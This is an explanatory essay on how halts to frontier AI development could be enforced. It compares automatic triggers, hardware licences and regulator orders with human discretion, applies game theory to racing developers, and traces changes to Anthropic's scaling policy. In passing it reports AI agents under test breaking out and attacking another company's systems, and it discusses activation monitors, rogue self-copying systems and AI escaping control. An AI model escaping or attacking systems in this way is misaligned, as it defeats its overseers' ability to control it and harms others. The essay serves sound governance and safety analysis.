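# Automatic Triggers or Human Judgment: How to Enforce a Halt in AI Development

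## What does it mean to take a halt out of human hands?

A halt, in AI policy, is a stop to training, releasing or running an AI system, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Most proposals for halts concern frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models and have published policies on when they would hold work back. Lawmakers have also begun to write legal powers to order halts. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as the company's first pause in development over safety.

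People who agree that a halt may be necessary still disagree about who, or what, should bring it about. Discretion is the power to decide at the time whether to halt. Automatic enforcement brings about the halt when a condition set in advance, called the trigger, is met, without anyone deciding at the time. A household fuse is automatic in this sense because it cuts the current without anyone choosing to. Hardly any proposal for AI is as simple as a fuse, because stopping AI work can mean several things, each of which takes several steps.

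### Training, release and operation

A developer trains a model by running an enormous number of calculations on thousands of specialized chips. The result is a large file of numbers, the model's weights. The computing power this takes is usually called compute and is often measured in total arithmetic operations. A company can halt training by stopping a run or by not starting the next one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. The pause covered the latest models that OpenAI meant to deploy, and the company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

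A company can also finish a model and withhold it from the public. Anthropic did this in the spring of 2026 with a model called Mythos, which it considered too good at finding software vulnerabilities to release publicly, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. But the developer can still use a withheld model, and one of the most valuable uses is building the next model. A waiting period is meant to address this by barring a company from using a new model to improve later ones for a fixed time after training. According to *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has committed to 14.

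Switching off a system that people already use is different again. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5, which had been public for three days, and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*).

The phrase "kill switch" usually refers to stopping a running system. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) defines a kill switch, or emergency shutdown system, as a means of rapidly shutting down a process that an organization believes is contributing to ongoing harm, and cites the systems that halt refineries and chemical plants in hazardous conditions. With a promise to stop developing AI, by contrast, the harm has not happened yet, so the evidence for stopping is a forecast. The halt may have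 to last for months or years, and the company has to keep to it while nothing visibly goes wrong.

Emergency shutdown also poses different engineering problems from other halts. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) covers it in a separate appendix, where the problems are finding which machines a rogue system is running on and keeping it from spreading. The paper's main list, for halts outside an emergency, is about tracking chips, monitoring data centers and setting thresholds for capability and compute.

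A working off switch does little by itself to ensure that a promise to stop developing AI is kept. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall interviewed Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, who thinks a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable, but that companies would lack the incentive to use even a trivial one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses "Off Switch" more broadly to mean all the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let the world halt AI development on demand. A state could build all of that machinery and still never use it.

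### The five steps of a halt

Any halt takes five steps. Someone or something has to measure the quantity the trigger refers to, judge whether the measurement meets the trigger, order the stop, carry it out, and eventually allow work to resume. Each step can be automated or left to human judgment independently of the others, so asking whether a whole halt is automatic is usually too coarse.

The alarm procedure that OpenAI described in August 2026 combines automatic measurement with human judgment. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or a piece of one) and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which review the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity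 unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Those teams also have to order the pause and carry it out, and the published procedure includes no mechanism to stop the run if they do nothing. A timer that cut the run off at minute 30 would automate both steps, though people might still be able to override it, that is, to cancel or suspend a halt that the rule requires. OpenAI apparently wants to move in this direction, since Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes its goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

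One party can order a halt and another carry it out, and the halt carried out can differ from the one ordered. The government's order of June 2026 covered foreign nationals, but Anthropic's withdrawal covered everybody. The authority to order a halt or the means to carry it out can also be missing. Perez examined 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80 percent of them. Where someone could have arranged a stop but nobody had, informational, economic and societal harms mostly lacked a clear legal or institutional authority to order one. Physical harms and systems that act on their own mostly lacked the technical means to carry one out. Two language models coded these incidents. All of the incidents are harms that have already happened, so the figures are much more relevant to off switches than to promises to stop training.

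Enforcing a halt also involves deciding when work may resume. After its July security incident, in which AI agents under test broke out and attacked another company's systems, OpenAI reviewed its paused workloads one at a time to decide which could safely restart. It restarted the large training run on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. OpenAI set those requirements itself and judged when it had met them. Anthropic's withdrawn models returned in stages, ending on July 1, after the company had trained a filter against the flaw that worried the government. Few rules govern the decision to restart. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding stopping requirements in seven, but none gave a complete account of when operation may resume.

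If a halt ends after a fixed waiting period, resumption is automatic. A rule could instead require the developer to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Someone then has to decide whether to accept the argument, so the last step requires human judgment even if the other four are automated.

### One threshold, four designs

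Many companies' promises to halt are if-then commitments: if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place or work stops. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, gives an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. In his example, X is a tripwire capability, an AI ability named in advance as dangerous enough to require costly safeguards or a halt. The ability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Karnofsky imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Nobody can test this directly, since that would mean making the weapon, but testers can approximate it by giving volunteers comparable laboratory tasks with harmless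 materials. The commitment can also include a buffer, so that the trigger fires before a model reaches the tripwire.

Suppose that every three months during training, a company called Larkmoor has volunteers with no background in biology attempt such tasks with the model's help. Larkmoor's trigger fires if more than 5 percent of them succeed. The company is then supposed to stop training until it can protect the model's weights from theft and keep users from getting this sort of help. In March, 7 percent of the volunteers succeed.

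If the threshold is advisory, Larkmoor's executives have promised only to consider the result. They could stop, ask for a second trial, decide that this batch of volunteers was unusually able, or carry on training while the security team catches up, all without breaking the promise. Real policies have come close to this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve companies and found that most lacked clear, binding commitments to halt. It cites xAI's wording that the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

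Suppose instead that the rule is binding and staff carry it out, so training must stop if the result is above 5 percent. The executives can no longer weigh the 7 percent against anything else. The head of training gives the order and engineers end the run. But people still have a lot of discretion. The testers chose the volunteers and decided how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities, and a model can look incapable until somebody prompts it differently or gives it better tools. The board can amend the policy, perhaps the week before a trial. Larkmoor may also have an escape clause of the kind Karnofsky suggests for early voluntary commitments. The clause would release it if a developer outside the commitments came close to building a more capable model, and Larkmoor would decide what counts as close. Staff can also disobey the rule, although anyone who has seen the result will then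 know that the company broke its word.

If an outsider, such as a government agency, controls the stop, Larkmoor must report the 7 percent and wait. The agency judges whether the result meets the trigger, issues the order and decides when training may resume. Larkmoor's engineers still end the run, and Larkmoor still does the measuring unless the agency sends its own testers. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would create a somewhat similar power. TechTarget reports that under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a developer to throttle, suspend or shut down a system in certain circumstances.

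There is about as much discretion here as before, but the people who hold it lose no revenue by ordering a halt. But they may know less than the company does, and they may order stops that the company thinks are mistaken. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic argued that the flaw behind the government's directive was narrow and already known. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have left unclear who would hold such a switch, what it would turn off and what would justify using it.

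Hardware can also carry out the stop. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, proposed chips that run only while they hold a valid "operating license", according to Axios. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a center for AI research at Berkeley, described to Hall a version in which each chip stops working unless it receives a message every minute. If a server renewed Larkmoor's license only after receiving a signed trial result of 5 percent or less, the 7 percent result would leave the license unrenewed and the run would end. Nobody at Larkmoor would have to order the stop, and training would no longer continue by default.

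People still made choices, mostly earlier, when they chose the trial and the 5 percent. Someone also signs the results, and whoever holds the keys to the server can issue a new license, so that person can both decide to resume and override the halt. A designer could remove the testers as well by replacing the trial with a limit on compute, because chips can count operations but cannot observe a laboratory trial. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes similar mechanisms to prevent training runs that exceed agreed thresholds. But a count of operations is much weaker evidence than a trial about whether the model could help anyone build a weapon.

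### Two answers

The four designs differ in when people make the choices and whether those people are the ones who would bear the losses from a halt. This matters because a promise to halt is supposed to reassure the public, a regulator, or a rival. It does so only if it is a credible commitment, a promise that others have reason to believe will be kept even when keeping it hurts the promiser. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, expresses the belief that Anthropic can build AI safely, and adds, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise states no trigger and leaves every step to Anthropic. The central question is whether promises like this become credible only when enforcement is taken away from the people who would have to stop.

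One view is that a halt should be automatic, because a useful trigger will tend to fire just when the new model is most valuable and competitors are close behind. Whoever has discretion at that point has the strongest reason to override the halt. Everyone else can foresee this, so they discount the promise from the day the company makes it. Better wording does not help if the same people interpret it, and an outsider helps only to the extent that nobody can pressure them. The remaining option is to set up the halt beforehand so that nobody has a decision left to make when the trigger fires. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a promise by the United States not to strike first with AI-derived weapons. Its options include weapons with built-in constraints against first use, and the automatic locking or destruction of key American assets if the country struck first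 anyway. It presents these as speculative and far outside current policy, for a situation in which ordinary assurances had failed.

The other answer is no, because nobody can yet write down in advance a condition that reliably identifies the danger. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that many evaluations then in use could look ill-conceived within a year or two, and doubted that anyone could ever entirely rule out that a given model has a tripwire capability. A mechanism that acts on such measurements will produce false triggers, when it fires without danger, and missed triggers, when it fails to fire despite danger. After a few expensive false triggers, its owners will look for a way to disconnect it. A missed trigger may be worse, since people who trust the mechanism have less reason to keep looking for danger. People exercising judgment can respond to evidence that nobody imagined when the rule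 was written, and they can be held accountable for their decisions. Law, penalties and outside inspectors can give them reasons to stop when stopping is costly, and OpenAI's staff did stop in 2026, at what the company called "great cost and delays to frontier research".

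## Why might a sincere promise to stop be broken when the time comes?

Suppose Larkmoor's executives sincerely promised to stop if a model became dangerous, and the same people are still in charge. They may carry on training anyway when the trial result is 7 percent, even if they are no greedier or more careless than before. People with the same aims and good information can have sound reasons to make a promise in January and to break it in March.

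### The best plan and the best choice

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The classic treatment is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), which contributed to their 2004 Nobel Prize. One of their examples is a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build houses there, so it announces that it will never pay for flood protection. But once the houses exist, its best option is to protect them. People can foresee this, so they build, and the government ends up paying for the army's engineers to put up dams and levees.

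Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if each period's choice is the best available, taking earlier decisions as given and assuming that policymakers will choose in the same way later. In the flood plain, the consistent policy is to build the dams, even though everyone would do better if the government could be relied on to refuse. Once the houses are up, whoever decides about the dams has no reason to consider how the expectation of dams affected the decision to build them there.

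The paper's main example is inflation. In its model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when prices rise faster than people expected. A policymaker who picks the best option each year is therefore tempted to push inflation a little above expectations. People come to expect this, and the economy gets high inflation with no less unemployment than under stable prices.

Even a well-meaning, far-sighted policymaker can break a sincere promise. Kydland and Prescott say that their case against discretion does not assume that policymakers are "stupid or evil", and the policymaker in their model takes the whole future into account. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem arises even in a society of identical households.

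A promise to halt AI development has the same structure if other people act on it. A legislature might put off a licensing law, or cautious researchers might agree to work at Larkmoor, because they expect the company to stop when the trigger fires. By the time it fires, their actions have already given the company much of what the promise was meant to secure, but the company has yet to make the sacrifices that halting requires.

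### What a halt costs Larkmoor

To use invented numbers, a halt would cost Larkmoor 30 units in delayed sales and idle staff. If the danger is real and the company continues, society loses 200, of which Larkmoor bears 20. Larkmoor also loses 5 in reputation for breaking its promise. It loses 25 by continuing and 30 by halting, so it continues, even if everyone at the company accepts that the danger is real.

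To get the general condition, let H be the cost of the halt to the company, D the total harm from continuing, s the share of that harm that the company bears, and R the penalty for breaking the promise. The company halts only if

R > H − sD.

Here H − sD is 30 − 20, so the penalty must exceed 10 to change Larkmoor's decision. A penalty of 9 would have no effect. Adding a fine of 6 to the existing reputational penalty of 5 would be enough, as would a liability rule that raised Larkmoor's share of the harm from a tenth to more than an eighth. If the model turned out more valuable than expected and a halt cost 60, the penalty would have to exceed 40.

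Larkmoor will rarely be sure that the danger is real, and this doubt raises the penalty needed to make it halt. If its executives put the chance at one-half, they expect the company to bear only 10 of the harm, so the penalty must exceed 20. Society would lose 200 if the danger were real, so if the halt costs nobody but Larkmoor, it is worthwhile for society whenever the chance of real danger is above 15 percent. At 15 percent, the penalty would have to exceed 27 for the company to agree.

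Much of this gap is an ordinary conflict of interest, because Larkmoor bears only a tenth of the harm. A company that bore all of it would halt without a promise. But there is also a time inconsistency, because Larkmoor's reason for promising to stop is gone by the time it has to act. Suppose that in January it sees a one-in-four chance that the danger will turn out to be real, and that regulators would drop a rule costing it 4 if they were sure it would then stop. Leaving reputation aside, stopping costs Larkmoor 10 more than continuing, or 2.5 on average, so in January it would gain 1.5 from being certain to stop. If the danger proves real in March, the regulators have already dropped the rule, and stopping would cost Larkmoor 30, while continuing would cost 25, including the damage to its reputation. If the regulators foresee this, they keep the rule, and Larkmoor loses a bargain it sincerely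 wanted.

### Giving up options

In January, then, Larkmoor should be willing to pay for something that would take the March decision away from it. The economist Schelling (1960) analyzed such arrangements in *The Strategy of Conflict*, whose second chapter, first published as *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), argues that a bargainer can gain strength by giving up options.

Schelling imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and a seller who knows this. The buyer can say he will pay no more than $16,000, but the seller has little reason to believe him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so he would rather walk away. The seller can accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer has gained by making one of his own options worse, and Larkmoor would gain in the same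 way from a penalty above 10.

The tactic has two weaknesses. It achieves nothing unless the other side can see and understand the commitment, and the person who holds the bet may agree to cancel it. Suppose Larkmoor has signed a contract to pay an insurer 15 if it trains past the trigger. When the trigger fires, Larkmoor would be 5 better off if the insurer cancelled the contract and let it continue. The insurer receives nothing if Larkmoor halts, so it should be willing to accept 3 or 4 to cancel. Schelling suggests making such bets with many people, so that negotiating with all of them costs too much, or with an institution whose business depends on never renegotiating.

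Automatic enforcement goes further, because it leaves nobody to negotiate with. Schelling's examples include the time lock on a bank vault and trucks with signs warning that the driver cannot control the lock. For threats, he recommends leaving "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion", because once a threat has failed to deter, both sides would like a way out of it. The doomsday machine of nuclear strategy is the extreme case of such a threat.

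Kydland and Prescott want rules simple enough that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggest, as one possibility, that Congress could legislate economic rules that take effect only after two years. These proposals stop well short of automatic enforcement. A similar delay at Larkmoor would keep the board from amending its policy the week before a trial, but people would still carry out the halt.

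### When rivals are the reason

In these examples, Larkmoor would continue even if every competitor had stopped. A company may also break its promise because it expects its competitors to continue. These two causes need different remedies, though people often confuse them.

The essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* gives a simple model that can produce either situation. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to halt or race. If both halt, both get 0. If one races alone, it wins, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. The winner's AI may then escape control, which is a catastrophe for both. Winning is worth 20, losing −20 and catastrophe −180. With a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first.

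| | B halts | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 0, 0 | −28, 10 |
| **A races** | 10, −28 | −9, −9 |

A developer that races alone has a 95 percent chance of gaining 20 and a 5 percent chance of losing 180, for an expected payoff of 10. A does better by racing whether B halts (10 rather than 0) or races (−9 rather than −28). The same is true for B, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which each developer races although both would be better off if both halted.

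With a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, the table changes.

| | B halts | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | 0, 0 | −52, −20 |
| **A races** | −20, −52 | −36, −36 |

Now A would rather halt if B halts, and race only if B races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and who each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the others. This preference begins when racing alone stops being worthwhile, at a risk of 20/(20 + 180), or 10 percent. At a risk of 20 percent, A should halt if it thinks there is at least a 44 percent chance that B will. At 11 percent, it would need to be about 90 percent sure.

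If A installs a mechanism that is certain to halt its training, it removes its temptation to race in the first table. But B's best reply is still to race, which leaves A with −28 instead of the −9 it would get if both raced. Showing B the mechanism does not help, because B would race anyway. The penalty for racing has to apply to both developers. If it exceeds 10, neither gains by racing against a rival that has stopped, and if it exceeds 19, halting is best whatever the rival does.

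Binding oneself is much more useful in the second table, provided the rival can see it. Once B knows that A must halt, B is choosing between 0 and −20, so it halts too. If A keeps its mechanism secret, B may still fear a race and keep going, which may leave A with −52. A doesn't have to bind B if both estimate the risk the same way. But if B puts the risk at 5 percent, it faces the payoffs in the first table and will race. A can't inspect B's beliefs, so it will probably want B bound as well, or a mechanism that releases A if B carries on.

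Schelling concludes that if one party to a promise can move first, only the second mover needs to be able to bind itself, but if they move simultaneously, both do. Developers train in parallel for months, which seems closer to moving simultaneously. The model in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) accordingly lets a commitment stand only when all parties agree to it, and anyone who joins and then acts unsafely may face sanctions. In the model, developers who would act safely under an agreement act unsafely without one.

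Countries also have difficulty seeing what their rivals have done. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) notes that research on better algorithms is harder to monitor and prevent than access to compute. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, expects this to limit how long restraint could last between countries that distrust each other. A country might be able to show a rival that its chips are idle, but it would struggle to show that its researchers have stopped working on algorithms.

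Researchers have not settled which table describes the actual race. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that competitors tend to accelerate when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks. When the risks are larger, competitors may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that for states the race is a trust dilemma, as in the second table. They reason that if superintelligence would be as decisive as advocates of racing believe, racing would greatly increase the danger of war and of losing control of the AI.

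*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for when a state is better off pausing than racing, assuming that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas imply that pausing alongside a pausing rival becomes worthwhile once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Pausing while the rival races requires a ratio of about 8.9. Between those ratios, each state would want to pause only if it trusted the other to pause too. The paper also finds a lopsided case in which the leader prefers to pause but the state behind it sees a chance to overtake, and binding the leader does not remove that state's incentive to race.

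Statements from company leaders don't settle the question either. According to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), an interviewer at Davos asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. He replied, "I think so." A developer in the second table would give that answer truthfully, but a developer in the first could also give it without losing anything, since both would prefer a joint halt to a race.

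### Keeping promises without a machine

People often keep promises that go against their interests, even when no mechanism forces them to. Textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's privileges, and Schelling explains that this right is useful because it enables a company to borrow money and sign contracts. A law could similarly penalize a company for breaking its promise to halt. If regulators caught one breach in four, a fine above 40 would deter Larkmoor even without damage to its reputation. If Larkmoor were certain to be penalized, a penalty between 10 and 30 would make it stop when the danger was real but let it pay and continue when it knew the trigger was false.

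The prospect of future dealings can also deter cheating, as a penalty would. Schelling thinks that many agreements hold only because cheating would destroy later opportunities worth more than the immediate gain. If being trusted is worth 2 a year to Larkmoor, and it would lose that trust for ten years by breaking a promise, the loss is 20, which is more than enough to deter cheating. Schelling also suggests splitting a large bargain into small ones, so that each side can test the other with little at risk. Two rivals might both halt for two weeks before either relied on the other to halt for a year.

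Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show how two profit-maximizing AI firms could hold each other to a slower pace with no government involved. Each firm chooses how fast to develop, and the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits rises as the leading firm moves further ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is in a middle range, either racing or slowing to the pace of safety research can be stable. If it is high, racing by both firms at all times is no longer stable. A simple threat can sustain the slower pace: if either firm speeds up, both race from then on.

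This is a real argument against the need for automatic enforcement, but it has limits in the model. In the middle range, a firm cannot bring about the safe outcome by slowing down alone. In one example, a leader that slows until its rival catches up and then resumes racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing from the start. And if firms can hide their progress for long enough before releasing an AI model, the threat of a future race no longer deters them in part of the range where it otherwise would.

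Repeated choices can also make temptation worse. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development has the higher payoff in every round, whatever the other player does. Two players who are always safe can expect a total payoff of 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each, reduced by the risk they have accumulated. The unsafe players therefore do worse once that risk passes about 13 percent. A company that decides each week whether to train for one more week faces a similar temptation.

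Whether a company keeps its promise probably depends mainly on how much future it expects to have. If Larkmoor thinks that the next model will decide the race within two years, losing 2 a year in trust adds up to only 4, so it breaks the promise. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) takes the pessimistic view that companies cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards without external enforcement, in part because of pressure from shareholders. Even if that is right, the enforcement need not be automatic, because a regulator or a court could supply it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds a reason to be wary of automating it, namely that commitments made through AI systems could prevent recourse when the stakes are high and could enable extortion.

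Some evidence exists on how well reputation alone makes AI companies keep their promises, though it concerns promises that are easier to keep than a halt. In 2023 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 of these companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3 percent, but the average was 53 percent. On protecting model weights the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that protected its weights well but didn't disclose it would also have scored badly, so these figures don't prove that the companies broke their commitments. But customers and regulators had only the same public information, so they could hardly punish a company for breaking a commitment when they couldn't tell whether it had done so or had just not disclosed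 its compliance.

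## What happened to the AI companies' own written triggers?

From late 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety policies built around if-then commitments. These came much closer to promising a halt than the White House commitments did. But each company ran its own tests, interpreted the results itself and could rewrite its policy.

### From test to safeguard

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes criteria for choosing tripwire capabilities. The danger should be large, with a substantial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion, or at least a nontrivial chance of one costing more than $100 billion. The capability should be one that might appear fairly soon, and its description should help testers design a test for it. The safeguards should also be difficult, because a company could adopt an easy one at the first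 hint of trouble and would not need an if-then commitment. So tripwires, by design, cover the cases in which keeping the promise is difficult and a company has most reason to break it.

Karnofsky sketches six tripwires, including the ability to automate AI research and the ability to make professional persuasion far cheaper. In his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, the only one he follows from start to finish is the weapons tripwire that Larkmoor tests for.

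The cheapest such test is to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. If it answers worse than a person working without an advanced model, it would probably be a poor substitute for an expert adviser, and the company can carry on. A good score is only weak evidence that the model could replace an adviser, because answering questions is much easier than coaching an amateur through months of laboratory work. Testers then need a harder test. They can connect novices by chat to a human expert who plays a future AI, find out where the novices get stuck, and turn those moments into questions for a model. They can also run laboratory trials like Larkmoor's, which are slow and expensive.

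Karnofsky uses the term "limit eval" for the hardest test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. In this case, the model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passes might still be unable to help a real terrorist, but nobody would have a practical way of finding out. Karnofsky suggests that the company should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability and pay for the safeguards.

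The company needs two kinds of protection at that point. First, it must prevent users from getting the dangerous advice, however they phrase their requests. It can train the model to refuse, use another AI to monitor requests, or try to remove the dangerous knowledge, but it treats these measures as sufficient only if a dedicated team tries to get around them and fails. Second, it must keep the model's weights away from terrorists, because anyone who has them can undo the training to refuse. A company that cannot provide both protections should not release the model or even store it, which probably means pausing development once tests suggest that the tripwire is near.

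A halt is therefore a fallback, and a company can avoid it by having the safeguards ready in time. Karnofsky thought this approach could appeal to people who disagree about AI. Those who expect the capability soon would expect important safeguards soon, while those who doubt it will ever appear would expect the company to do little more than run tests.

Karnofsky warned readers not to expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. His example timeline had one or two years of voluntary policies, followed by industry standards and outside audits, with regulation possible after about two years.

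### What the companies promised in 2024

By the time Karnofsky wrote the primer, all three companies had promised to stop in some circumstances, but they had kept different amounts of discretion. OpenAI's rule was the most definite. OpenAI graded models from low to critical in four categories of risk, one of which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It could release a model only if it graded the risk remaining after safeguards medium or lower, and it had to stop developing the model if it graded that risk critical.

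Anthropic promised to pause deployment and development as needed until it had the safeguards that a model's capabilities required. Google DeepMind wrote that if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, it would put work on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise early-warning tests, so it could keep this promise without stopping. It would also decide case by case which safeguards a given capability required.

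The thresholds were vague too. One of OpenAI's referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" in creating a weapon, and Anthropic's referred to a substantial increase in the risk of deliberate catastrophe. Karnofsky points out that this hardly mattered while models failed the easy tests, because a weak model was far from the threshold on almost any reading. Once models passed those tests, whoever designed the harder ones would have a lot of room to decide what the words meant.

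Two of the three policies involved the board or the wider staff in important decisions and mentioned plans for outside audits, but no outsider had the power to order a halt. The companies also expected to change their policies. OpenAI labeled its framework a beta version, Google DeepMind ended its own with a list of issues to address later, and both have since revised their frameworks. The 2025 grading of twelve companies' frameworks showed that revision has not generally produced firm triggers.

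### Two years of amendments at Anthropic

Anthropic logs the changes to its policy, so outsiders can follow what happened to each trigger. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, the first version, from September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required, and committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In a later review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says it defined the safeguards for levels 2 and 3 in detail but left levels 4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it had a better idea of what more capable models would be like.

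Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, weakened several links between test results and their consequences. Under the original policy, stricter safeguards would have applied automatically once a model reached a threshold for autonomous replication, roughly the ability to copy itself and keep going without human help. The changelog records that Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint, which prompts further evaluation. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the threshold partly to have one at all, and that it no longer believed such abilities, at the level it had first considered, called for level 3 safeguards. By the company's later judgment, automatically enforcing the original threshold would therefore have produced a false trigger.

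The same version stopped specifying tests in advance and instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic argued that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The version also dropped a sixfold safety buffer, because the science of testing could not yet support a precise figure.

On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) admits to four lapses in the policy's first year. In one, it completed a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. In another, it had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of compliance. In the new text, Anthropic relaxed both of the rules it had failed to meet, extending the three-month interval to six months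 and removing the buffer.

These were small matters, and the company's reasons are plausible. It used the three extra days to get better performance out of the model, which makes a test more informative. A mechanism that stopped training whenever an evaluation ran late would have penalized the company for careful work. But a company delaying an unwelcome result could give the same reasons, and an outsider would struggle to tell the two cases apart.

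In version 2.1, of March 2025, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one. It argued that dangerous capabilities do not fall neatly into levels, and promised to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

In May 2025, Anthropic responded to the weapons tripwire by activating its level 3 safeguards for some models as a precaution. The company could not establish that its models had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic has since said that the safeguards were feasible at a reasonable cost.

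In this case discretion led to more caution than a strict reading of the trigger required. But on May 14, version 2.2 had already narrowed the level 3 security standard. The earlier text explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders, and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one by using a trick to defeat a model's safeguards than by stealing the model. This may be right, but the change made the security requirement easier to meet in the same month that the company had to meet it.

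### Dropping the unilateral pause

In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed another threshold, the one for automating AI research. But it admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like", and it replaced the policy two weeks later.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it believes the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding safeguards for very capable models are now recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In place of the old commitment, it promises to publish goals for its safety work and grade its own progress toward them. It also promises to report on its models' risks every three to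 six months, and outside experts must review these reports in certain cases.

The first reason Anthropic gives for doing this is that it struggled to tell whether a trigger had fired. Its models fell in the gap between Karnofsky's easy tests and his limit evals. They passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a large laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials are also so slow that more powerful models are available before they finish.

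Safeguards were the other difficulty. Anthropic had hoped that by the time its models became very dangerous, governments would be helping with protections no company could provide alone, but governments had been slow to act. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". The company could have defined levels 4 and 5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

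The policy itself gives a further reason. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

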